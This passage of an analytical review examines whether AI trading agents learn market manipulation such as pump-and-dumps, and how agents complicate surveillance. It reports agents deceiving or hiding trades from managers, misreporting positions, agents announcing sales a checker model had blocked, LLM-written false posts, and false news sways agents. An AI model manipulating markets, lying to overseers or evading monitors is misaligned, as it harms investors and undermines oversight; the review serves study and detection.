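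How accurate a detector appears can depend heavily on how doubtful events are labelled. When La Morgia and colleagues ran their detector on days further from the known pumps, it flagged 86 more events that they couldn't link to any announcement. They believed nearly all were real pumps whose organisers had deleted the evidence or used private groups. They may be right, since the price patterns looked much like those of the known pumps. But if all 86 were false alarms, the detector's overall precision would be about 76%.

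Announced crypto pumps are plentiful but a poor guide to stock fraud. Their organisers publish the starting time, and the crowd buys within seconds. The schemes in Aggarwal and Wu's SEC sample typically lasted months, and nobody announced when they would begin. A program that looks for a burst of orders in a 25-second block could easily miss an organiser who recruits victims one chat group at a time.

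Some researchers avoid the shortage by generating artificial data, which they can label perfectly. Mehta and colleagues simulated 1,000 accounts, including 200 that took part in pump-and-dumps. They set the price to rise slowly while the organiser accumulated shares, shoot up during the pump and then decay, all within two weeks. They also added decoys to make the task harder, and their best program reached an F1 score of 61.4%. The label "suspicious" covered the victims as well as the organisers and their helpers, so a program could score well by flagging people who had lost money. The simulation also contained no six-month schemes, so we can't tell from the score whether the program would recognise one.

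## How a trading algorithm can learn the practice unprompted

Mehta and colleagues scripted the pump-and-dumps in their simulated data. Other researchers instead put a program in a simulated market, reward it for profit and see what it learns to do.

### The argument from reward

A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for trading profit gets the same reward for a dollar from a buyer who researched the company as for a dollar from a buyer who believed a false post. Suppose one trading rule earns $500 a day, and another earns $800 because it also misleads other traders. Training that works properly will favour the second rule, since the reward includes no penalty for misleading people.

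This argument seems correct about which of the two rules training favors, but it doesn't show that training will ever produce the second rule.

An agent can only learn tactics that its available actions allow. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trader rewarded only for profit learned to spoof if it could place and cancel limit orders.

The market in which the agent trains also has to react to its trades. Developers usually evaluate trading programs by backtesting, which means replaying recorded prices and calculating what the program would have earned. The recorded prices stay the same however much the program buys, so a program trained on such replays cannot learn that its buying can raise the price.

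Even in a market that reacts, the agent has to try the behaviour before training can reinforce it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting them. A price war would have deterred the rival and paid for itself, but the models rarely tried one and never learned to use it. A pump-and-dump requires several actions in the right order, which random trial and error may seldom produce.

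The delay before a scheme pays off also makes it harder to learn. Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step the agent waits. With a factor of 0.99 and one action every 30 seconds, a profit made an hour later counts for about 30% of its value, and one made a full trading day later for less than 0.1%. An agent with these settings might learn a scheme that lasts minutes, but it would have almost no reason to learn one that lasts 202 days, the median in Aggarwal and Wu's SEC cases.

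### A program that learned to start a trend

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested the argument with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random solutions and improves them by repeatedly selecting, combining and changing them. Each solution was a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta ran every list in an artificial market alongside 900 simulated investors and measured its profit. The 400 most profitable lists survived unchanged. The algorithm replaced many of the others with mixtures of survivors, made random changes, and ran the market again. Testing 10,000 lists in each of 1,500 generations took 15 million market simulations.

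The simulated investors expected the price to return to a fixed fundamental value but also expected recent trends to continue. Mizuta drew the strength of each tendency at random for each investor, and the maximum for trend-following was 100 times the maximum for the pull towards fundamental value.

In the winning list, the program bought heavily near the start, which raised the price. The investors treated the rise as a trend and kept buying after the program had mostly stopped, so the price continued to climb above the asset's fundamental value. The program then sold gradually for more than it had paid. Without these trend-followers, its selling would have reversed the price rise its buying had caused.

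Mizuta then repeated the search with the program's trades disconnected from the price, as in a backtest. This time the best list mainly bought shares because they were cheap relative to their fundamental value. Mizuta concluded that developers who train only on recorded prices need not worry about their programs discovering manipulation this way. That conclusion doesn't apply to programs that train in a simulator where their trades move prices, or that continue to learn while trading real money.

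The result is little more than an existence proof. Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once. All 15 million markets used the same random numbers, so the winning list fitted one particular sequence of events and did not provide a rule for trading in a new market. Mizuta accepted both limits and argued that a single example is enough to show that unintended manipulation is possible. That argument is fair, but the strong trend-following made prices in this market unusually easy to move. The program also made no statements, so the manipulation it found was trade-based.

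### Profit from the shape of price impact

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, removed the followers altogether. In their market, the only thing an agent can exploit is the way the price responds to orders of different sizes. If impact is linear, equal purchases and sales cancel out. They used a curved impact function instead:

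f(v) = θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ

Here v is the amount traded in one step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and f(v) is the lasting change in price. The sign term makes purchases raise the price and sales lower it, and θ sets the scale. The exponent δ is below 1, so a larger order moves the price less per unit than a smaller one. If δ is 0.1, doubling an order increases its effect on the price by 7%.

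Because a small order moves the price almost as much as a large one, a trader can push the price up with many small buy orders and then sell in a few large ones. A temporary cost limits this strategy. A buyer pays κ × v per unit above the current price, and a seller receives that much less, so large orders are expensive.

Tsaknaki and colleagues worked out the best strategy for a trader who buys at one fixed rate and sells at another. With 21 steps, δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, it is to buy about 0.184 units a step for 18 steps and sell 1.10 units a step for three.

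| | Total traded | Change in price | Cash before temporary costs | Temporary costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 purchases | 3.30 units | +0.00152 | −0.00237 | 0.00018 |
| 3 sales | 3.30 units | −0.00030 | +0.00469 | 0.00109 |
| Whole round trip | 0 | +0.00122 | +0.00232 | 0.00127 |

The cash figures leave out the starting price, which cancels because the trader sells exactly as much as they bought. Each sale is six times as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 20% further. Because there are six purchases for every sale, the purchases together raise the price about five times as much as the sales lower it. After temporary costs, the expected gain is about 0.00104.

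This gain depends heavily on δ. With δ = 0.5, the square-root rule that many studies of real markets support, and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed gain falls to about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth of its earlier value.

The researchers then tested whether a reinforcement learning agent could find a profitable round trip without being given the formula. The agent received only the time, its holdings and the price, and it trained on 500 simulated trading periods. The researchers compared the agent with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the impact function but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility (the size of the random price movements at each step).

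| Average gain, in ten-thousandths | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-speed strategy, true formula known | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Learning agent | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated formula, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated formula, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |

At the two lower volatility levels, the agent's profit was small but statistically significant (p = 0.01 and 0.001). It beat the conventional method when both had the same amount of data, but the conventional method did better at the lowest volatility when it had ten times as much. Tsaknaki and colleagues also count the 5,000-order version as significantly profitable at the middle level, but its profit differed significantly from zero in only 5 of 100 repetitions, about what chance would produce.

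At the highest of the three volatility levels, neither the agent nor the two-speed strategy that used the true formula made a profit distinguishable from zero. The manipulation still has the same expected gain at this level, but the results of individual round trips vary about 140 times as much as that gain, so it would take more than 75,000 round trips to detect the profit reliably. This level is also the most realistic, because the researchers based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The agent succeeded only in markets less than a fifth as volatile.

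The agent also learned to buy first and sell later partly because of the set-up, rather than from profit alone. The rules required it to end with no holdings, so it had to sell whatever it had bought. The reward formula gave it credit for buying at a positive price, although a purchase costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end.

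The agent does seem to have learned how much to trade. With 20 equal purchases followed by one sale, buying more than about 0.14 units a step loses money on average, and this pattern can earn at most about 0.0005. The agent's trades became smaller during training, and its average gain at the two lower volatilities was 0.0005.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a market in which a trade's effect on the price grew with the square root of its size. They placed one large institutional trader among 20,000 retail traders who tended to buy after the price had risen. The large trader was a small neural network rewarded for the final value of its portfolio. It settled into a repeating cycle of about 222 trading days: about 26 days of heavy buying, 38 days of buying and selling at once to push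 the price up, 130 days of selling, and 28 days for the price to settle.

The pattern resembles a long pump-and-dump without the false claims. All 20 test runs were profitable, with an average return of 37.7% over 2,000 trading days, or only about 4% a year. The researchers had allowed wash trading and programmed it to raise the price, but the cycle was profitable without that effect. When they switched it off, the average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%. The title's claim that square-root impact is "necessary" applies to cycles that sustain themselves indefinitely in a simplified mathematical model of the market. A trader can profit from a single push without square-root impact.

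### A trader that also posts

The trading agent in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) could post on social media, whereas the programs described so far could not communicate with anyone. The agent traded on a simulated exchange that replayed every order in one stock from a real day on Nasdaq. It could see its own holdings and open orders, and snapshots of the order book taken every five seconds.

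About every 30 seconds, the agent produced two numbers. The first, between −2 and 2, was a request to buy or, if negative, sell up to 2,000 shares. The second, between −1 and 1, set the sentiment of a post about the stock. The agent could hold or be short at most 1,000 shares.

A small version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 wrote the post for the agent. Software turned the second number into words, such as "extremely negative" for −1, and instructed the model to write as an opinionated stock analyst who had seen the latest orders and felt that way about the company. After one very high number, the model wrote that Apple was about to have a "MAJOR MOONSHOT", partly because of a forthcoming iPhone with the A16 chip, although Apple had been selling phones with that chip since 2022.

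Each post went into a feed with many others that language models had written from the historical orders. A second program, the reading trader, took a random sample of recent posts about once a minute. It used another language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence score. It added up the scores in each category, took the category with the highest total as the current mood, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow.

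The learning agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action. Byrd stresses that it received no other direction and had no information about what its outputs meant. The sentiment number was just another output that training could adjust to raise the reward.

Byrd tested eight stocks and one index fund on five days each. Both programs traded in two sets of 180 trials, but the learning agent could post in only one set. The averages below cover all nine securities, and each "day" of profit comes from one hour of trading.

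| | Agent can't post | Agent can post |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent's average daily profit | $532.87 | $803.04 |
| Reading trader's average daily profit | −$17.30 | −$19.75 |

The agent's profit rose by about 50%, and the loss of the trader that read its posts grew by 14%. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to use its posts to make that trader buy or sell in ways that benefited the agent.

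### How solid the 50% is

Byrd reports no significance test, and profits varied widely between trials. In the posting condition, the agent's result on Tesla ranged from a loss of $3,671 to a gain of $6,789. If the trials were independent and divided equally among the nine securities, the $270 increase would be about 1.4 standard errors. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in six.

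This rough test may be too strict. Both conditions used the same securities, so comparing matching days would remove some of the variation. The published averages don't allow that comparison. The median profit, which a few extreme trials can't distort, rose on eight of the nine securities. That is better evidence for Byrd's conclusion than the 50% figure.

However, the agent's average profits also changed by hundreds of dollars when there were no posts. Without the reading trader, it averaged $837 on the chipmaker AMD and $164 on Tesla. When the reading trader was present but nothing was posted, it averaged $437 on AMD and $826 on Tesla. The reading trader's orders could explain part of these changes, but its presence raised the agent's overall average by only about $15, so much of the movement was probably noise. The apparent effect of posting on these two stocks was about as large as the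 changes that occurred without posts.

The evidence from the reading trader is weaker still. Its loss was 14% greater when the agent could post, but that is only $2.45 a day. It did worse on only four of the nine securities, and Amazon accounts for the whole increase. On the other eight, its average result improved slightly.

The agent's extra $270 therefore did not come mainly from the reading trader. Manipulation is still possible, because the reading trader's orders could have moved the price and let the agent profit from the replayed historical orders. But those historical orders stay fixed when the price changes. In a real market, some traders would cancel or change their orders, which could shrink or eliminate the profit.

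Byrd also tested both conditions on the same hour of data that the agent had trained on. When the agent traded alone, it averaged over $500 on that hour but only about $20 on a later half-hour of the same day. The experiment therefore shows what the agent could do in a market it had already practised in several times, but not whether its use of posts would work on a new day.

Finally, the reading trader could not learn, so it treated the agent's hundredth misleading post exactly like the first. Human readers may stop believing a promoter who keeps being wrong. Byrd suggests replacing this trader with a second learning agent, which might learn when to ignore the feed.

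### Influence or a pump-and-dump

Even if the whole $270 is real, it doesn't show that the agent learned to buy, promote and sell, because misleading posts could have raised its profit in other ways. The agent could also sell short, so it might have profited by posting negative messages and buying shares back at a lower price. Or it might have posted positive messages to get a better price for shares it was selling anyway.

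A step-by-step record of the agent's holdings, trades and sentiment numbers would show whether it was running a pump-and-dump. If it was, its sentiment would turn positive after it bought and stay positive until it had sold. Byrd reports only total profits and cautiously writes that the agent "potentially executes" pump-and-dump manipulation.

The experiment would also benefit from a third condition in which the agent posts with randomly chosen sentiment. The posts also describe recent orders, so they change what the trader who reads them sees even if the agent's choice of sentiment is useless. If random sentiment raised profits as much as the sentiment the agent chose, the agent wouldn't have learned to manipulate anyone.

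Byrd presented a later version at a conference on AI in finance in November 2025, under the more confident title *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025). *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), which studies manipulation by several agents at once, says more modestly that Byrd's paper shows a trading agent can use a language model to influence the traders it deals with. The February 2025 results are better described as profitable influence than as a pump and dump.

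The experiment shows how a scheme could be split between programs. The learning agent chose a number that raised its profit, without access to the meaning of the post. The language model, which had no stake in the price, invented details about Apple. One post falsely claimed that traders had sold 10,000 shares within minutes. Nobody had instructed either program to deceive investors, although Byrd had asked the language model for opinionated posts with a specified mood.

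### Other strategies that nobody asked for

Other research also supports the claim that harmful trading strategies can emerge without instruction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which an agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other traders rely on. The best-known work is about agents that learn to avoid competing with one another.

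In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulate traders who all receive the same private information about an asset. If they compete, each trades heavily on the information, and together they quickly move the price and use up the profit. The researchers replace the traders with simple reinforcement learning programs that cannot communicate. The programs learn to trade less, which leaves more profit for each of them and makes prices less informative for everyone else.

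Dou and colleagues (2024) offer two explanations in an earlier version of the paper. When there is little random trading, the programs learn that a sharp price move will be followed by a period of aggressive trading that hurts them all, so none of them benefits from trading more aggressively than the rest. When there is a lot of random trading, the cause is a flaw in how the programs learn. If a large order loses money through bad luck, a program seldom tries it again, but if the order makes money through good luck, the program repeats it until its average result becomes clear. Over time the programs abandon too many large orders, and the smaller orders they all place instead happen to be profitable.

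Tran and Yu examined this by copying a running market, forcing one program to trade more aggressively in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two markets. In their main trading test, the rival did not react at all, and the more aggressive trading raised the program's profit. With less random trading, the rival responded somewhat, but trading more aggressively was still more profitable. Tran and Yu attribute the main result to the learning flaw. They found that similar programs did punish deviations in a price-setting game, so the method can detect punishment. Their results are also a reason for caution about Byrd's experiment, because high profits alone don't show what strategy produced them.

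Aaron Brown objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves say there was none. His complaint about the word is reasonable, but less accurate prices affect the investors who trade at them in the same way whatever the behavior is called.

Trading less is nearly the opposite of pumping a stock, but a follow-up by the same researchers found behavior closer to a pump-and-dump. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Goldstein describes programs that could plan ahead to some extent, trading in a market that included momentum investors. When good news raised the asset's value, the programs bought together and pushed the price well above what the news justified, then sold as it fell back. They made money from the momentum investors without communicating with each other. The news was real, but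 the programs exaggerated the market's reaction to it.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than laboratory studies of people, because an algorithm can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That may be true of the algorithm, but the momentum investors were also simulated, and the strategy works only if real investors follow prices as predictably as the simulated ones do.

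### Language models with an ordinary profit goal

A language-model agent wouldn't have to discover promotion by trial and error, since its training text contains many examples of people promoting investments. To test whether such an agent would pump and dump unprompted, researchers would give it a holding, tell it only to make money, let it post to possible buyers, and check whether its claims were true. The closest tests each leave out part of this design, and experiments in which researchers tell agents to run a scheme don't show whether agents would do so unprompted.

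Researchers gave GPT-4 the role of an investment manager under pressure to perform, along with an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that this doesn't show an independent aim to deceive, because the model may have been continuing the story in its instructions. The model also made the trade much more or less often depending on how strongly those instructions discouraged it. The origin of the lie may not matter much to someone who loses money to such an agent. But the lie in this test only hid the reason for a trade from a manager, whereas the lies in a pump-and-dump are meant to raise a price.

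*Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) sets up two language-model traders that report their positions to a manager that never sees their actual trades. In one version, the manager divides a fixed budget according to the reports, so a trader can gain by lying. The trader would again be lying to a manager, not a potential buyer of the asset.

In other tests, agents make claims to customers but do not trade securities. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competing to win bids had a deception rate above 0.84 by default. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not help them win. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), expert agents sell services to customer agents with less information. *Your Agent Says Yes* cites this line of work as evidence that experts can sustain fraud.

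These results make it plausible that a language-model agent with shares to sell would exaggerate about them. They don't show how often it would. They also don't show whether it would buy shares planning to exaggerate about them, as a pump-and-dump organiser does, because a bidder exaggerates to win a contract it already wants.

### Evidence from real markets

All the learned manipulation described above took place in simulated markets. But Dou and colleagues noted in 2024 that the SEC had approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that large hedge funds were adopting AI. However, the order type decides how long to wait before trading, which gives it far fewer options than Byrd's agent, and using AI to trade is not evidence of manipulation.

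Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said there was evidence that machines in high-frequency trading were starting to cooperate without human involvement. This is the closest this research comes to a claim about real trading, but the paper gives no case or data to support it, and it concerns cooperation between trading programs, not false claims about a stock. The *Coscia* conviction did involve a program trading in a real market, but a person had commissioned it to place orders and cancel them.

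It would be hard to confirm from trading data that an agent learned to pump and dump unprompted. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms. Trading records alone can't show whether a person planned the trades, wrote a rule that produced them, or deployed an agent that learned them. An investigator would also need the agent's reward, instructions and training history, which the firm that built it would normally hold.

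## Why automated agents make a scheme harder to detect

Automated agents make a pump-and-dump harder to investigate mainly after the surveillance alert, when the investigator has to connect the price rise to particular people and show what they intended. The alert itself still goes off, because price and volume still jump. The evidence on this comes mostly from simulations and from reasoning about how investigators work now.

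### What an investigator loses

In an ordinary case, the best proof of intent is a message or a payment between the seller and the promoter. An agent that both trades and posts doesn't need to recruit or pay a promoter. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that handle money, sorts such agents into four levels of autonomy, from those that only give advice to those that manage a portfolio while people set "high-level goals and constraints only". At the highest level, nobody approves individual trades, so investigators with a search warrant might find no email explaining a trade, only an instruction to grow the account.

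A vague instruction to an agent leaves the deployer's intent unclear. The deployer may have wanted ordinary profits, or may have seen in earlier tests what the agent tended to do and kept the instruction vague on purpose. Records of those tests could settle the matter, if the deployer kept them. If the deployer wrote the scheme into the agent's instructions, that text is better evidence than most emails, because the agent received it before acting.

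Investigators also link accounts through shared personal details or closely timed trades. When agents do the trading, this method can miss accounts whose actions reinforce each other and link accounts that are unrelated. Suppose one firm's agent learns to buy quiet stocks and another firm's agent learns to post about whatever has started to rise. Each profits from what the other does, although the two firms have never been in contact and share no phone number or bank account. Conversely, hundreds of strangers may run agents that use the same model and read the same news. Their accounts could buy the same stock within the same second and look like a single ring.

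The records are also more scattered, because the company that supplies the language model may hold the text the model generated. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the records trading agents leave and found no study that captured coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.

Detection programs trained on past cases may also miss a learned strategy that doesn't resemble any of those cases. The simulated trader that Zhou and colleagues studied, for example, worked over many months and never made a statement. Tsaknaki and colleagues raise the possibility that autonomous agents will create new forms of market abuse. To profit, though, an agent still has to buy shares and sell them at a higher price. The usual search for accounts that bought before a rise and sold during it would therefore still find the agent, along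 with lucky investors. But the investigator may lose the familiar timing that helps to distinguish the agent from the investors.

Each action in a scheme may look unremarkable on its own. People post that a token is about to take off, other people buy it, and its creator sells some. A control that examines one order at a time may therefore flag nothing.

### Ten agents and a checker

*Your Agent Says Yes* tested a control of that kind with ten language-model agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. The agents could trade three established coins, whose prices followed historical data regardless of what the agents did. They could also create their own tokens, whose prices responded to trading, and exchange public and private messages.

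The researchers wrote the scheme into the agents' roles. One agent, the "whale", had $500,000 and instructions to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The promoter had $20,000 and instructions to buy in, build public enthusiasm and exit early. Three retail traders with $10,000 each had profiles that made them trust confident messages and follow rising prices. The other five agents included an insider, a short seller and a market maker. The experiment shows what the records look like when agents carry out someone else's scheme, and how a checker responds to the separate parts of that scheme.

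The researchers ran the market eight times, twice for each combination of coin prices (rising or falling) and checker setting (on or off). Each run lasted 72 cycles, and every agent took one turn per cycle.

The checker was another language model, which reviewed each financial request before it reached the exchange. It was given the request, the agent's name, part of the agent's memory and up to five of the agent's recent messages, but not the agent's role, its inbox or the other agents' conversations. It could allow, flag or block a request, but flagged requests still went through, and it had no control over messages.

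In the four runs with the checker on, it gave 5,435 verdicts. It labelled 2,878 requests as some form of misconduct and blocked 17.5% of them.

| Checker's label | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Liquidity exploitation (draining a token's market) | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messaging | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
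| Wash trading | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order) | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers explain the gap between 45.8% and 11.2% by saying that an organiser's attempt to sell can look suspicious in a single request, whereas coordination becomes visible only across several agents' messages and trades. That is plausible, but the percentages are not detection rates, because the same checker chose both the label and the verdict, and nobody independently decided which requests belonged to a scheme. The checker may also have treated some labels as more serious than others.

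The researchers reconstructed one scheme in detail. In the first cycle, the whale created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter for help. In the second, the promoter bought some, publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, and privately discussed when to sell. A retail trader bought MOON and cited the promoter's analysis. In the third, the whale and the promoter both announced that they had sold, although the checker had blocked their sales and their holdings hadn't changed. The retail trader sold about half its tokens after seeing the announcements. Much later, the checker blocked four more of the whale's attempts to sell. By the end of the following cycle, the whale held no MOON.

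The checker's labels did not reliably show each trader's role. It left the retail trader's purchase unlabelled, then labelled the same trader's sale as pump-and-dump. A follower's sale resembles an organiser's when each is judged alone.

The researchers used a stricter rule. They called a sequence a pump-and-dump only if the records linked the organiser's control or accumulation of the asset, promotion of it, another participant's position in it, and the organiser's later exit or attempted exit. The rule makes sense because each element is common among honest people. The MOON records would show only a founder selling some tokens if the promotion were missing, or a sales pitch that nobody had acted on if the retail trader's position were missing.

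They also graded the strength of the evidence. At the lowest grade, the records show an attempt; at the middle grade, account balances also change as the scheme would predict; and at the highest, there is proof that the scheme caused another participant's loss or made it harder for them to sell. The evidence on MOON reached the middle grade. The logs recorded balances only at the end of each cycle and had no identifier connecting a request to a change in balance, so they can't prove which request emptied the whale's account or that anyone lost money because of it.

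The checker may still have limited the whale's gains. In the runs with rising prices, the whale's account grew by an average of 6.8% with the checker on and 46.6% with it off. Each average covers only two runs, and the agents' ranking changed greatly between runs, so the researchers do not claim that the checker caused the difference.

These results all come from one model and one cast of scripted characters. The checker was deliberately limited, and one that could read every agent's messages might do much better. The results apply most directly to a wallet or broker that screens each order as it arrives, and less directly to an exchange's surveillance team, which can look back over weeks of trading.

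Using a language model for surveillance would not automatically solve the problem. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four recent models judged marked transactions in artificial trading records covering five kinds of manipulation, including pump-and-dumps. Each model saw the transaction and up to four others on either side of it. When neutral names replaced those that revealed traders' roles, the models' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A conventional detector trained on the same visible evidence did better than any of them. Some errors were unavoidable because the correct labels partly depended on information the models didn't have.

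The checker in the MOON case had access to the names of the agents making requests, GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru. Real brokerage accounts don't have names that reveal their owners' intentions, and the checker's block rates might have been lower without those hints.

### A rise and collapse with no scheme

An investigator could lower the alert threshold to catch unfamiliar schemes, but most alerts are already false, and trading agents can cause a new kind of false alarm.

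Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, filled a simulated stock market with language-model traders. Some markets contained 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. Every trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. After 20 rounds, the experimenters bought back all the shares at a fixed price. A share was therefore worth the same amount throughout:

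value = average dividend ÷ interest rate = 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

The traders had instructions to earn as much as they could. They submitted orders and price forecasts and kept private notes, but they had no way to promote the stock to one another.

On average across the markets, the price still climbed above 14 in the early rounds, peaked and fell back. Trading volume tended to peak at about the same time. On a chart, this would look much like a pump-and-dump.

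This happened because the trading agents expected recent price changes to continue. For each extra percentage point the price rose in the latest round, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 0.6 percentage points. They then bought based on those forecasts, which pushed the price up and seemed to confirm them. Human investors also extrapolate, but Ouyang and Sui note that people often fail to act on their forecasts. The agents acted on theirs much more consistently.

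The typical gap between the price and 14 depended on the model. It was nearly 11 units with Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.2 with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, and close to zero with DeepSeek V3. Letting language models trade therefore does not always produce bubbles, and several of the models that produced the worst ones are now old. These markets also had no human traders and did not allow short selling, which might have held prices down.

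The traders' private notes could easily mislead an investigator. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the notes for different kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the notes more often described following momentum, or buying an overpriced share to sell it later. In the log of a suspected organiser, a note like that would look like a plan to dump, even though a speculator may expect later buyers without having done anything to attract them.

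To tell a bubble from a scheme, an investigator needs evidence from outside the price chart.

| Evidence | Points to momentum-following agents | Points to a pump-and-dump |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the rise | Spread over many unrelated accounts | Concentrated in one account or a linked group |
| Timing of messages | No messages, or comments that follow the price | Claims that come before most of the buying |
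| Content of messages | Opinions about the trend | False statements about the asset or the poster's own trades |
| Sales near the top | Many sellers with no connection to any promotion | The promoter or an associate sells while the promotion continues |
| A simulation without the suspect's posts | The price still rises and collapses | Most of the rise disappears |

No single row is enough to identify a scheme, because a founder may own most of a company's shares for good reasons, and a sincere fan may post before everyone else. The last row also depends on how well the simulation represents the real traders.

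In the hardest case, an organiser spreads a false claim that persuades a few people to buy, and momentum-following agents then buy because the price is rising. Most of the buyers would never have seen the claim, so their records would look exactly like those from an innocent bubble. The size of the price rise would not show how much the claim mattered, either. When Ouyang and Sui mixed a bubble-prone model with a steadier one, the mispricing often fell between the levels each produced alone, but some mixed markets were as badly mispriced as those with only the bubble-prone model. The same small initial rise could therefore fade in one market and lead to a doubling of the price in another. An investigator would have to concentrate on the earliest purchases and on whether those buyers had read the claim.

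### When the readers are programs

Agents can also be the audience for a false claim. This matters more as investors let agents trade for them, because an agent may read a post and trade on it before its owner knows the post exists.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested a simple trading agent on historical data for 15 US stocks, over roughly 10,000 decisions. They added a fabricated item to the agent's information and compared its decision with the one it made without the item. The false items changed the decision 62% of the time on average. Text meant to override the agent's instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. The agent was working as designed when it acted on the false news, because its job was to treat news as evidence.

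The 62% includes changes in any direction, so it does not measure how often a promoter could get an agent to buy. But in a separate test with repeated false good news, the agent put about 80% of its available buying power into the promoted stock.

If 1,000 people's agents read the same false post and each buys $5,000 worth of a microcap, they buy $5 million worth in total. That is more than a hundred times what the most heavily promoted stock in Frieder and Zittrain's email study traded on its busiest day. Surveillance software looks for fake activity such as wash trades and spoofed orders, but it would find neither here, because each order comes from a different customer, uses that customer's money and results in a real purchase. Investigators would also find no coordination among the buyers, since none of them planned anything.

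Wang and Saxena contrast this with a traditional pump-and-dump, in which they say the manipulator's costs grow with the volume of trading the scheme has to generate. The contrast is overstated, because Jonathan Lebed's readers also placed genuine orders with their own money. The difference with agents is how quickly and uniformly the readers respond. Agents may also deprive investigators of their best witnesses. A person who falls for a tip can save the message and complain to a regulator, but someone whose agent acted on it may only notice a bad trade, and the post may be gone by the time they ask why the agent bought.

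The study measured one agent's decisions at a time, and the agent's orders did not affect prices. Wang and Saxena describe how large numbers of agents could distort a whole market, but they did not measure this effect.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three language models traded a single holding, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because they all sold their entire holdings at nearly the same time. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, so investigators couldn't rely on a halt to alert them to the crash.

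In the same simulated market, 400 agents that sold when prices fell also deepened an ordinary crash, with no false claim behind it, from 9.2% to 17.3%. A large, sudden price move is therefore not good evidence of a false claim when many of the traders are agents. Automatic halts and fixed loss limits outside the language model removed both effects. These tests involved falling prices, whereas a pump-and-dump needs agents to buy, so the results are little guide to how far a false claim could push a price up.

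Wang and Saxena note that the broker Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. That figure does not show how many of the agents use the same model or read the same sources, which determines whether they would all react alike.

Past hoaxes suggest that investigators can still catch a manipulator when the orders are genuine. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The sellers were investors with no part in the hoax, but the man who wrote the release had sold the stock short, and the FBI arrested him within a week. Someone who wants to profit from a false claim usually has to trade on it, or share the proceeds with someone who does, and those trades remain in the records no matter how many agents are involved.

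### Logs, re-runs and switching off the posts

There is a good argument that agents should be easier to investigate than people. A firm can store everything its agent read, wrote and did, then restore the agent to an earlier state and run it again, whereas nobody can recover exactly what a human organiser knew and was thinking at a given time.

Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct a trading decision: the timestamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the exact model and settings, and any human approval. In their fictional example, an agent reads a doctored headline on Day 1, stores the belief that Nvidia's prospects are good, and buys the stock on Days 3 and 5. With complete records, a reviewer can trace both purchases to the headline and see that a bond trade on Day 4 was unrelated. In a suspected pump-and-dump,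 similar records could show whether the agent had any basis for its claims and whether it was already preparing to sell when it made them.

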